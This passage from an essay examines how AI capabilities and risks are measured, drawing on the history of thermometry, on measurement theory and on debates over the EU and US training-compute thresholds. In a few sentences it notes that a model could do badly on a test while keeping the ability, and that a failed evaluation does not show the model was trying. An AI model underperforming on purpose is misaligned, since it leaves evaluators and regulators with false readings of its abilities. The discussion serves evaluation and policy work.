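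Nobody can build a perfect engine either. An ideal gas would show Thomson's temperature exactly, if all the heat it absorbs while expanding at a constant temperature turns into work. Real gases deviate slightly from this ideal. To find out by how much, Joule and Thomson forced gases through a narrow opening. An ideal gas would come out at the same temperature, while most real ones cool a little. But they had to measure the cooling with a thermometer, so the reasoning was still circular.

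### Epistemic iteration

Chang resolves the circularity through epistemic iteration, the process by which thermometer makers moved from boiling water to steam. People can even learn how flawed a standard is by using it, which he compares to seeing the scratches on his glasses while wearing them.

The correction of gas thermometers shows why a circle of this kind can be harmless. In 1887 Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier wrote the law for a real gas as

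pv = (1 − φ)RT

where p is pressure, v is volume, R is a constant and φ is a small correction for the difference between the real gas and an ideal one. From the experiments with the narrow opening came the estimate

φ = 0.001173 × (p/p₀) × (T₀/T)³

where p₀ is normal pressure and T₀ is the freezing point of water on the absolute scale. To calculate φ, a physicist needs to know T, but to calculate T he needs φ. He can break the circle by putting in the uncorrected temperature from the air thermometer.

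Suppose this temperature is 1% too high, or almost 3 degrees near the freezing point. Because the formula contains a cube, φ comes out about 3% too low. But φ is only about 0.0012, and 3% of that is about 0.000035. The corrected temperature is therefore wrong by about 0.0035%, or a hundredth of a degree. A second round, starting from the corrected temperature, would make the error far smaller. This method assumes that the formula for φ is sound, but it doesn't require knowing the true temperature at the start.

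Many philosophers have held that knowledge must rest on beliefs that need no further support, a view called foundationalism. Chang prefers coherentism, in which beliefs support each other. According to NYU's notes on his last two chapters, he measures progress by improvements such as greater precision, consistency and explanatory power, rather than by closeness to the truth, which nobody could check.

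Chang admits that the corrections can also fail to converge. NYU's notes compare iteration to Newton's method, which solves equations by repeatedly improving a guess. If the first guess is bad, the answers may never converge. Chang's example from science is alchemy, which he calls a "glorious dead end".

The corrections to the gas thermometer converged because they were small and the gas behaved the same way in every round. AI evaluators have neither advantage. A better harness can change a score by far more than a tenth of a percent, and companies will have released new models by the time evaluators have corrected a test using this year's.

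### When unlike methods agree

In *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* (2019), the philosopher Alistair Isaac replies to Chang and gives observation a larger role. He accepts that scientists go round in loops but denies that this cuts them off from objective facts. He argues that when methods based on different theories produce the same number, the number reflects something in the world.

His main example is Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a mole, a standard amount of a substance. In the early twentieth century Jean Perrin calculated it from the jittering of tiny particles suspended in a liquid. Robert Millikan measured the charge of one electron by watching drops of oil, then divided the charge of a mole of electrons by that value. In modern figures, this is about 96,500 coulombs divided by 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, or roughly 6 × 10²³. The jittering that Perrin used as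 evidence was a nuisance in Millikan's experiment. Other physicists got similar values from the blue of the sky and the radiation of hot objects.

Isaac notes that all of these methods assumed that matter is made of particles, so their agreement can't establish that it is. But none of them assumed the value of the constant.

Coherentists can point to cases where people make the measurements agree. The world's official time is a weighted average of many atomic clocks, and a clock gets more weight if it has matched earlier averages. The philosopher Eran Tal, whose work Isaac discusses, concludes that knowledge of this average's stability is in the first instance knowledge of how the clocks behave. Avogadro's constant is a better case for Isaac because Perrin didn't adjust his particles to match Millikan's oil drops.

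AI evaluators can't yet use Isaac's full argument, because it requires methods that give the same precise number, and AI tests usually agree only on which models are better. Evaluators can use an older and weaker argument, which Isaac attributes to the philosopher Wesley Salmon, that agreement between different methods is evidence of a common cause. For example, mercury rises, ice melts and a hand feels warm in the same situations, so it's reasonable to suspect that one property causes all three.

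But measures of distinct properties can also agree if the properties rise together. Among children aged 5 to 12, shoe size and vocabulary both increase with age. Both would rank the children in a similar order, so someone might conclude that shoe size and vocabulary measure one underlying property. Among adults, the agreement would mostly disappear.

AI companies have tended to improve many abilities at once by training larger models on more data. Scores in programming and biology could rise together for this reason even if they depend on separate abilities. If a company trained a small model mainly on biology, testers could no longer rely on the programming score as a warning. Agreement between methods is better evidence when the methods differ more, and when testers have checked it on a wide range of models, including some built to be good at one thing and bad at another.

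### Is the property a quantity at all?

All of these answers assume that there is a quantity to measure. The representational theory of measurement instead sets a condition for this, which is that numbers measure a property only if relations between the numbers match relations between the things measured. For length, a longer rod must get a larger number, and two rods laid end to end must get the sum of their separate numbers. Perrier's axiomatic approach comes from this theory.

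Rizza (2025) complains that recent philosophical accounts have separated this theory from the scientific work that gives it a purpose. The connection is easy to see in the measurement of hardness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* describe the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which can scratch others. Scratch tests give only an order, but later methods allowed scientists to measure hardness on a ratio scale, so the type of scale depended on what they could do with the minerals.

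For AI models, even the order can fail. Suppose that three models, A, B and C, attempt three tasks:

| Task | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | A | B | C |
| Writing convincing scam emails | B | C | A |
| Planning a chemical synthesis | C | A | B |

Model A beats model B on two of the three tasks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. If "more capable" means "better at most tasks", then A is more capable than B, B is more capable than C, and C is more capable than A. No set of numbers can represent this, because A's number would have to be larger than itself.

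The psychologist Joel Michell makes a related criticism of psychometrics, the measurement of mental traits. He argues that psychologists assume traits such as intelligence are quantities, when they should test this as a scientific hypothesis. People can be ordered from less to more able even if there is no fact about whether two gaps in ability are equal. A statistical model that produces scores on an interval scale doesn't show that the trait is a quantity, because the modeller built the scale into it. Isaac counts Michell among the measurement realists, who think that the quantities science describes really exist.

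Michell has a kind of test in mind. In 1964 the mathematicians Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed that the order of results can provide evidence about quantity, even without any measured amounts. Suppose that success depends only on a model's ability minus a task's difficulty. Write a, b and c for the abilities of three models and d₁, d₂ and d₃ for the difficulties of three tasks. Suppose also that model A does at least as well on task 2 as model B does on task 1, and that B does at least as well on task 3 as C does on task 2. Then

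a − d₂ ≥ b − d₁

b − d₃ ≥ c − d₂

Adding these and cancelling b and d₂ gives

a − d₃ ≥ c − d₁

So A must do at least as well on task 3 as C does on task 1. If testers reliably find the opposite, no choice of abilities and difficulties can make the model fit the results. Passing such tests on many sets of tasks would be some evidence that ability has the structure of a quantity.

The history of the thermometer is a problem for a strict version of Michell's demand. People put numbers on thermometers long before they could show that differences in temperature were quantities, and they needed those thermometers to find out. But they were lucky that temperature turned out to be a quantity. Michell's challenge is most serious for thresholds that depend on the size of a gap, such as those requiring a ten-point safety margin.

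### How writers on AI evaluation take sides

Perrier argues that AI evaluation needs more theory because its results can't be compared. He wants researchers to state which changes to a system or test don't affect what a measurement means. He adds that proving that a property can't be measured would also be useful, because people would then know not to rely on controlling it.

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, are more direct: "Any proper measurement starts with a theory". They treat a capability as a disposition, a stable feature defined by what would happen under certain conditions. A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. To measure how fragile it is, an engineer hits identical glasses with increasing force and records how often they break. In the same way, an evaluator could give a model sums with more and more digits and find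 where its success rate drops below some level. They write this as

p(v | π, θ)

This is the probability of a behaviour v, given the conditions π and the system's hidden properties θ. The evaluator keeps the system the same and varies the conditions. A single average score can't show how the probability changes with the conditions, because it mixes easy and hard ones.

Voudouris and colleagues ask for a fairly modest theory. An evaluator needs a hypothesis about which features of a task affect success, and evidence that they do, but doesn't need to know what happens inside the model. They admit that nobody yet has such a theory for cybersecurity or deception, and compare the situation to early thermometry. The comparison suggests that evaluators can begin before they have the theory. The committee of 1777 found that water depth mattered by varying the depth, and didn't need to explain why.

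Theory matters more when testers can't observe the behaviour directly. Voudouris and colleagues suggest assessing dangerous abilities with harmless tasks that have a similar structure and extrapolating from the results, as engineers estimate the strength of a material without breaking it. But agreement on the harmless tasks can't show that the dangerous ones share their structure.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, ask for something between a full theory and none. They write every conclusion from a benchmark in the form

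M(F) ∧ A → I

M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A is a set of additional assumptions, and I is the inferred conclusion. The measurement and the assumptions together must imply the conclusion.

In the simplest case, an evaluator concludes that a model would do about as well on new questions of the same kind. To do so, the evaluator must assume that the questions did not influence the model's training, that they are independent random samples from one population, and that there are enough of them. With 100 questions and a true success rate of 70%, the typical sampling error is √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or about 4.6 percentage points. With 1,000 questions, it is about 1.4 points.

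Conclusions about safety need stronger assumptions. Suppose that a model fails 95% of a set of hacking tasks, and its developer concludes that it couldn't break into a power company. The failure rate doesn't establish that the tasks are similar to a real attack, that a better harness wouldn't have helped much, or that the model was trying, so the developer is assuming all three.

Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a similar mistake in social science. In the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers tried to predict events in young people's lives, and every model did badly. Some then considered whether life outcomes are fundamentally unpredictable. To conclude this, they would first have to rule out other explanations, such as too small a sample or important facts that nobody had recorded.

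One proposal is that researchers state the conclusion they want, list the assumptions it needs, collect evidence for and against each one, and narrow the conclusion if the evidence is weak. This seems the most practical proposal for someone who has to set a threshold now. But it doesn't identify assumptions that researchers have overlooked, as thermometer makers overlooked dust for a century.

Kalaitzidis (2026) argues in *The Evaluation Trap* that every benchmark contains a theory of the ability it is supposed to measure, whether or not its designers notice. Companies build models to do well on the benchmark, people come to define the ability as doing well on it, and designers base the next benchmark on that definition.

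Kalaitzidis distinguishes this from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people aim at it. Under Goodhart's law, the real target stays fixed while the measure drifts away from it, but in the process he describes, the target moves too. More agreement between benchmarks would not help, because they could all reflect the same narrowed idea of the ability.

Kalaitzidis's remedy is to start with the claimed ability, work out what a system would need to have it, and check whether a system without those features could pass the test. This may be too demanding for risk thresholds. A model that breaks into a hospital's network by recombining memorised attacks does as much damage as one that reasons from scratch. The difference matters for predicting what the model will do on an unfamiliar network. Kalaitzidis reasonably says that people should reject his proposal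 if ordinary benchmarks predict behaviour in new conditions as well as tests designed his way.

According to Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, modern AI has advanced mostly by trying things and keeping what works. Researchers have found reliable patterns this way, such as the tendency of performance to improve with more compute, but he thinks most of these patterns hold only in closely related settings. AI researchers have few laws that apply as broadly as the law of gravity, which physicists can use for both a falling stone and the Moon.

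### Where AI differs from temperature

Temperature is a single property, and a thermometer can put any two objects in order. AI systems are harder to rank because they have many abilities, which don't improve evenly. For example, Nguyen notes that models that can solve research-level mathematics problems have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. People who set thresholds can partly avoid this problem by measuring a narrower ability than general capability, such as finding flaws in a particular kind of software.

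It's also unclear what the tester should measure. It could be the trained network alone, the network with its harness, or many copies working together. A threshold meant to prevent harm should probably cover whatever people can use. But then the object being measured changes whenever someone writes a better tool, even if the network stays the same. Perrier notes that AI systems can also change as they learn, so a different result on a second test may come from a fault in the test or a real change in the system.

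Another difficulty is that scores depend on the choice of tasks. Suppose that model A completes 90% of a set of programming tasks and 40% of a set of biology tasks, while model B completes 60% and 80%. On a test that is four-fifths programming, A scores 80% and B scores 64%. On a test that is four-fifths biology, A scores 50% and B scores 76%. Observing the models does not show which mixture is correct, so someone has to choose. For a risk threshold, the obvious basis for choosing is which abilities could do the most harm.

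AI companies can also train their models to do well on published tests, so using a standard can change the thing it measures.

### Questions for any AI standard

The arguments about temperature suggest several questions to ask about a proposed standard for AI:

- Which parts are a choice, and which are claims that could be false?
- Do two versions of the same test give the same result? If not, the test fails before anyone needs a theory.
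- Have testers compared it with methods that could go wrong in different ways? They should include models for which abilities that usually rise together have come apart.
- What is supposed to stay the same, and why should it do so for models that don't exist yet? The answer can be a modest hypothesis about which conditions matter, as long as some result would count against it.
- If the threshold depends on the size of a difference, what shows that equal differences in score are equal differences in ability?
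- When people revise the standard, do the corrections get smaller? They also need to run some of the same models on the old and new versions, or they won't be able to compare past readings with later ones.

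## Why did lawmakers choose 10^25 and 10^26 operations?

The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 operations to include the most advanced AI models of late 2023. The United States chose 10^26, which was more than any known model had used at the time. Neither number came from evidence that models become dangerous at that amount of compute, and both are harder to defend than the decision to use compute as the measure.

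### How to count training compute

One way to count training compute starts from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips reach in practice, since they spend some of the time waiting for data. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one A100 running at full speed for a week performs

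312 × 10^12 × 604,800 ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 operations

Reaching 10^25 operations would take about 53,000 of these chip-weeks, or about 132,000 at 40% utilisation. A company with 10,000 chips would then need 13 weeks to reach 10^25 and two and a half years to reach 10^26.

The other way starts from the size of the model and the amount of data:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. For every token of training text, the computer uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds.

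The two methods can give different totals. For example, chips often repeat some calculations to save memory, and only the hardware count includes the repeats. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that there is no standard method but think the details hardly matter, because the compute behind leading models was growing about fourfold every year. At that rate, a 20% error in the count equals less than two months of growth, and the gap between 10^25 and 10^26 equals about twenty months. An error of 20% matters little for tracking the industry, but a company just below the threshold will care about it a great deal.

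### What the EU's rules require

The AI Act has a special category for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. A model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*). Its provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

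The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model crosses the threshold, or after it becomes known that it will. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* points out that companies plan large training runs well in advance, so they can usually know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold.

A provider can contest the presumption but bears the burden of proof, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The provider's argument must concern what the model can do. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that good safeguards alone aren't enough to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also put a model below 10^25 in the category, based on criteria such as its number of users and its access to tools.

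Lawmakers also have to decide which operations count. The Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, includes all the work meant to improve a model before release, such as pre-training (the initial large training run), generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1%, and that companies fine-tune the same model so often that constant recounting would be impractical. Their 1% figure predates reasoning models, which get much more of their ability from later training. The choice of method can change whether a model crosses the threshold. If a company uses 9.5 × 10^24 operations for pre-training and 10^24 for everything else, its model exceeds 10^25 only when both are counted.

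In July 2025 the Commission added two more numbers in its guidelines. The first is a rule of thumb that a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, according to the Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. The same page describes the 10^25 threshold as under review. The second is that a company modifying someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 10^25. The Commission wants the vast majority of developers to be able to build on existing models without an excessive burden, according to its *General FAQ*. The guidelines show how the Commission will enforce the Act, but they aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act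 authoritatively.

### What the American rules require

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The threshold was lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genes and proteins. Companies had to tell the government about training runs above these thresholds, describe how they protected the resulting models from theft, and share the results of any safety tests. The order did not require testing, though Heim and Koessler think a company with no results to report would have looked irresponsible. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

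The 10^26 threshold remained in use in state laws after the federal executive order was revoked. California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26.

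### Which models the lines included

The EU nearly chose 10^26 too. On 28 November 2023, the government then chairing the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, circulated a compromise text. The Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) would have presumed that models above 10^26 FLOP had high-impact capabilities. It would also have set a separate threshold for commercial reach of 10,000 registered business users.

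Ten days later, on 8 December, the negotiators reached a political agreement with a compute threshold of 10^25 operations. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, one of the most contentious and heavily lobbied topics in the talks had been whether to regulate the developers of these models at all.

The Commission explained its choice of the 10^25 threshold in a set of questions and answers, which EuPC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reproduces. It said the threshold captured the most advanced models of the day, "namely OpenAI's GPT-4 and likely Google DeepMind's Gemini". It added that extra duties were reasonable because people did not yet understand the capabilities of models above the threshold well enough, and such models could pose systemic risks.

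Even so, after a Commission press conference on the deal, Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act* reported that it was "completely unclear" for whom the stricter rules were intended. This was partly because companies often kept secret how much compute they used. By July 2024, Heim and Koessler could find only one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, that had officially been reported to exceed 10^25 operations. They had to rely on outside estimates for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

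No model was known to have officially reached 10^26 operations when negotiators agreed on the EU's AI Act, so a presumption of systemic risk set at that level would probably have applied to nobody. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 brought the leading companies under the rules. The American order used 10^26, which meant that its general reporting duty would start with the next generation of models.

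### Lines based on harm and lines around the leading models

A regulator who wanted to derive a compute threshold from evidence of harm could start by testing models trained with 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 operations. The tests might measure how much each model helps untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. If the help became substantial somewhere between 10^24 and 10^25, the regulator would set the threshold below that point. Later tests could show that the threshold was too high or too low.

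In its explanation, the Commission starts with the leading models and gives a number that captures them. Any number between the training compute of GPT-4 and that of the models just behind it would have captured the same models, and 10^25 is a round one. Evidence about harm can't show that this number is wrong, because the number describes which models were ahead in 2023.

There is still an argument for monitoring the models trained with the most compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* accepts that GPT-4 could not design a biological weapon, but argues that if a later model can, it will probably be one of these. Lawmakers can apply this argument without knowing how much compute makes a model dangerous. It assumes only that new dangers tend to appear first in the models trained with the most compute, and that someone should be watching when they do.

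But the 10^25 threshold stays fixed as the most advanced models improve. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler read this as meaning the most advanced models at any given time, since lawmakers would have named a date if they had one in mind. On that reading, the definition changes as models improve, so the threshold, which reflects the leading models of 2023, matches it only if the Commission keeps updating the number, as Article 51 empowers it to do.

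### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, then both at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, give several reasons for using compute to decide which models to examine more closely.

Most importantly, compute roughly tracks risk. Models trained with more compute tend to predict text better, models that predict text better tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose more risk of harm. Each of these links is loose, so the overall link between compute and risk is looser still. If each quantity had a correlation of 0.8 with the next, and nothing else connected them, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. That is strong enough to help sort a large number of models, but too weak to judge a single model by.

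A company also knows the figure early enough to improve its security before training, but it cannot test a model's abilities until the model exists.

A compute threshold is hard to evade because a company that uses less compute with the same methods will get a weaker model. A company could more easily evade a limit on test scores by making its model do badly on the test while keeping the ability being tested.

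Outsiders can also check the figure, because cloud companies that rent out chips can tell how much computing a customer uses without seeing the model or its training data.

Finally, training costs rise with compute, so a high threshold exempts small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^25 run costs about $7 million and a 10^26 run about $70 million. The Commission estimates that a 10^25 run costs tens of millions of euros. Heim and Koessler's lower figure covers only chip rental for the final run, at a price they call optimistic.

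They conclude that compute should determine which companies have to notify a regulator and test their models, and that the test results should determine which safeguards are necessary. They compare this to how the US Environmental Protection Agency assesses ecological risks. The agency first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and carries out a full assessment only if it does. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that a mistake matters less when the duty is light, such as when a developer has to register a harmless model because it exceeds the threshold.

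This arrangement handles false alarms better than misses. Testing can clear a harmless model that exceeds the threshold, but a dangerous model below it may never be tested. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate such models, though someone has to notice them first.

### Hooker's critique

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She first objects that none of the policies justifies its number. She notes that larger models produce more toxic text and leak more private training data, but researchers have observed this in models trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations. These known harms don't explain the choice of either threshold, so lawmakers must be worried about future harms that they haven't specified.

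She also argues that size is a poor guide to ability. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. On one public leaderboard, the average score of the best models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because training compute depends on the amount of data as well as the number of parameters. By the formula above, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 operations, while one with 176 billion parameters trained on 400 billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10^23. A small model that beats a large one may therefore have used more compute. But Hooker is right that better data and methods let developers do more with the same compute.

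She also criticizes the lower American threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models. One model, xTrimoPGLM, had already exceeded it by a factor of six, and neither it nor others near the threshold seemed clearly more dangerous than earlier models. Developers could avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set. Galactica, a large model with some biological abilities, probably wouldn't have counted as a biological model.

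Other objections concern how operations are counted. Suppose a developer trains two models separately, with 8 × 10^24 operations each, and combines them into one product. The total is either 8 × 10^24 or 1.6 × 10^25, depending on whether the rule applies to each model or to the product, and Hooker found no guidance on this. The count also doesn't reflect safety training, so two models with the same compute get the same treatment even if only one refuses dangerous requests.

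Hooker cites an estimate that work done after the main training run can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, and she takes this as a reason to distrust any threshold based on training compute. Heim and Koessler cite the same estimate but suggest that regulators could leave a margin of about a factor of ten. They expect such improvements to help large and small models alike, so the models with the most compute should stay ahead.

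Heim and Koessler's main reply is that Hooker overlooks what the thresholds are for. If compute only decides which models get tested, it doesn't have to measure risk accurately, and the tests can show the effects of good safety training. This reply works well for the American order, which required only reports, but less well for the EU, where exceeding the threshold also brings duties to reduce risks and improve security. Heim and Koessler admit that these duties may be more than a filter should trigger, and hope that the codes of practice, which spell out the duties in detail, will make the safeguards depend on test results.

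None of this explains why the filter should be set at 10^25 or 10^26. Heim and Koessler describe the risk at each level of compute as highly uncertain, and their recommendation is only conditional. They say a regulator in 2024 should pick 10^25 if models like GPT-4, with all their later improvements, already seem to need oversight, and 10^26 if no existing model has worrying abilities. The choice then depends on what GPT-4 can do, which testers can examine directly.

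## Does the same amount of compute keep meaning the same risk?

A regulator who sets a threshold at 10^25 operations because GPT-4 seems to need oversight is also predicting that other models trained with the same amount of compute will pose roughly the same risk, whether another company trains them or OpenAI does so three years later. This is a claim of invariance, and the AI Act's preamble makes a version of it when it says thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and systemic risk.

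### From compute to prediction error

The best evidence for the claim comes from scaling laws. Researchers train a series of models by the same method with more and more compute, and measure how well each one predicts text it has not seen. The results usually lie close to a curve of the form

L = E + k/C^a

C is training compute and L is the loss, or average prediction error, which is the logarithm of perplexity. E is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, because some text is unpredictable. Researchers fit E and the constants k and a to their results.

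Suppose E is 1.7, a is 0.15, and a model trained with 10^25 operations has a loss of 1.86. The avoidable part of the loss is 0.16. Ten times as much compute multiplies that part by 10^-0.15, or about 0.71, reducing it to 0.11 and the total loss to 1.81. Each further tenfold increase removes the same fraction of the avoidable loss that remains.

The pattern also shows up across companies. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, includes a chart from the research institute Epoch AI that covers 231 language models. In the chart, models with larger training runs clearly tend to have lower losses.

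Scaling laws are the kind of theory that defenders of a standard are supposed to provide, since they describe what should stay the same and under what conditions. But their constants hold only for a particular training method and kind of data, so a company that finds a better method gets a different curve. Nobody has derived the curve from anything as general as the laws of thermodynamics. Heim and Koessler describe scaling laws as observations of past models that may not hold for future ones.

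### From prediction error to harm

The formula has no term for what a model can do. A small, steady improvement in prediction can produce a sudden improvement on a task, depending on how testers score it. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model must get all of them right. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes the task 12% of the time (0.9^20). At 98% per step, it completes the task 67% of the time. The same improvement therefore looks more sudden to a tester who scores whole tasks than to one who scores single steps.

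Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, though on some of these, performance improved again in the largest models. Erben and colleagues report that compute weakly predicts a model's average performance over many tasks but doesn't reliably predict its performance on any single one. This is a problem for safety because a regulator may care much more about one ability, such as designing a pathogen, than about the average.

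The formula also leaves out everything outside the model, including attackers and defences. Heim and Koessler add that greater capability both lowers and raises risk. A more accurate model makes fewer dangerous mistakes, but people can misuse it for more ambitious purposes and tend to rely on it more. In 2024 they knew of no data that could show which effect was larger.

So even if the link between compute and prediction error were perfect, equal compute would not guarantee equal risk. That link also changes over time.

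### Better methods move the line

Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a training method needs to reach a given level of performance. Researchers improve it with better model designs, better training procedures and, on broader definitions, better data. If efficiency improves by a factor of g every year, then C operations after t years achieve what g^t × C operations would have achieved at the start:

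L = E + k/(g^t × C)^a

To keep the loss the same, g^t × C must stay the same. A model that needed C operations at the start therefore needs only C/g^t operations t years later.

If the compute needed to match a given model falls by a factor of three every year, a model that took 10^25 operations to train could be matched after three years with 10^25/27, or about 3.7 × 10^23. If it falls by a factor of six, the figure is 10^25/216, or about 4.6 × 10^22. This is below 10^23, the Commission's rule of thumb for deciding whether something is a general-purpose model at all. At that rate, a company could match the leading models of late 2023 in late 2026 using less compute than either of the EU's numbers.

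In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that efficiency was improving about sixfold a year, but with a range from 1 to 50. At the bottom of this range there is no improvement and the threshold needs no correction. The range gets wider with every year that someone tries to correct for:

| Improvement per year | Operations needed after one year | Operations needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^25 | 10^25 |
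| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| 50 times | 2 × 10^23 | 8 × 10^19 |

The last figure is about three days' work for one A100 chip at full speed, which is not enough to train anything like GPT-4. An improvement of 50 times a year can't have continued for three years, and if the rate varies, good and bad years will partly cancel out. But even if we knew that the true rate was between three and six times a year, the highest corrected threshold after three years would be eight times the lowest. That gap is nearly as large as the one between the European and American thresholds.

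The Royal Society's committee could correct boiling points for air pressure because De Luc's rule gave the correction for each inch of mercury. Regulators have a similar formula, but its most important number is missing. The theory shows which way to move a threshold if they want it to track capability, though it gives them almost no help in deciding how far to move it.

Measuring g properly would require training models by old and new methods at several sizes and comparing them. Erben and colleagues consider such experiments prohibitively expensive for most researchers and ask whether the authorities that enforce the AI Act could pay for some. A single rate might not be enough, because Heim and Koessler note that some improvements made after pre-training work better on larger models. Efficiency would then rise faster for leading developers than for everyone else.

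As training has become more efficient, the leading companies have tended to build larger models rather than use less compute. The change in what a given amount of compute can produce therefore matters most for the companies behind them, which can reach last year's abilities with much smaller training runs.

### What the count leaves out

Scaling laws describe pre-training, but companies now get a growing share of their models' abilities from reinforcement learning afterwards. The model attempts problems, such as writing a program that must pass certain tests, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Heim and Koessler's figure of about 1% of compute for work after pre-training no longer holds for every model. According to Erben and colleagues, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model after pre-training, mainly to improve reasoning.

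The EU counts the compute used to teach a model to solve problems, but including it doesn't make the total a better guide to the model's abilities. An operation spent this way may improve the model's mathematics far more than one spent on predicting web pages. Two models could each be trained with 10^25 operations and have quite different abilities, depending on how those operations were divided between the two kinds of training.

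Distillation also weakens the link between compute and risk. A developer trains a small model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Suppose the teacher took 5 × 10^25 operations to train and the student took 10^24, including the operations used to produce the teacher's outputs. The student gains some of what the teacher learned from the larger training run, but its own count is only a tenth of the European threshold. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, expect distillation, fine-tuning and small specialised models to make compute a poor proxy for risk. Amazon and Microsoft were among the project's supporters, though the paper states that its views are the authors' own.

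Training compute also excludes the compute used to run a model. People can let a model reason for longer, or run it many times and keep the best answer. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a computer system in 30% of attempts. If ten attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%, though the model's training compute hasn't changed. Even an unskilled attacker could pick out the attempt that worked, because a working attack is easy to recognise.

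Training and use can also overlap. In self-play, which produced the game-playing system AlphaZero, a model learns from games it plays against itself. Playing these games involves much of the same computation as using the finished model, but the games serve as training data. Erben and colleagues expect methods like this to make the boundary between training and use harder to draw, and they warn that any fixed definition of training compute will encourage companies to design around it.

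OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, shows that these problems occur in practice. Epoch AI estimated that it took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, released about half a year earlier, yet GPT-5 ranked higher on benchmarks. A compute threshold between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the stronger GPT-5.

Ordinary progress in efficiency could explain part of this. At a rate of sixfold a year, efficiency improves about 2.4 times (√6) in half a year, so GPT-5 could have matched GPT-4.5 with less than half the compute. The compute figures are also estimates from outside OpenAI. But OpenAI's best model did not come from its largest training run, which counts against an assumption behind using compute as a filter, that new dangers will appear first in the models trained with the most compute. A threshold well below both models would still have caught them, which is a good reason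 to leave a wide margin.

### Effective compute

If a better method gets more performance from each operation, a regulator could try to account for this by measuring effective compute. This is the amount of compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with an older method.

Suppose a company trained an old model with 10^25 operations, and its new method reaches the same loss with 2.5 × 10^24, making it four times as efficient. If the company uses the new method for a full 10^25 operations, the new model has an effective compute of 4 × 10^25, measured against the old one. A threshold set in effective compute wouldn't need to be lowered every year, because the measurement would already account for gains in efficiency.

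It is hard to choose what counts as "the same performance". Suppose the new method matches the old model's score on a programming test with only 10^24 operations. By that measure it is ten times as efficient, and the new model's effective compute is 10^26. If the threshold is 5 × 10^25, the model is below it when the regulator measures performance by loss, but above it when the regulator uses the programming test.

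Heim and Koessler see a dilemma in choosing between loss and test scores. Loss is fairly easy to measure and changes smoothly, but it may be only weakly related to what a model can do in the world. Test scores are closer to real abilities, but they can jump, and companies can manipulate them. Testers would also have to agree on whether to test the model before or after fine-tuning, and whether to let it reason step by step before answering.

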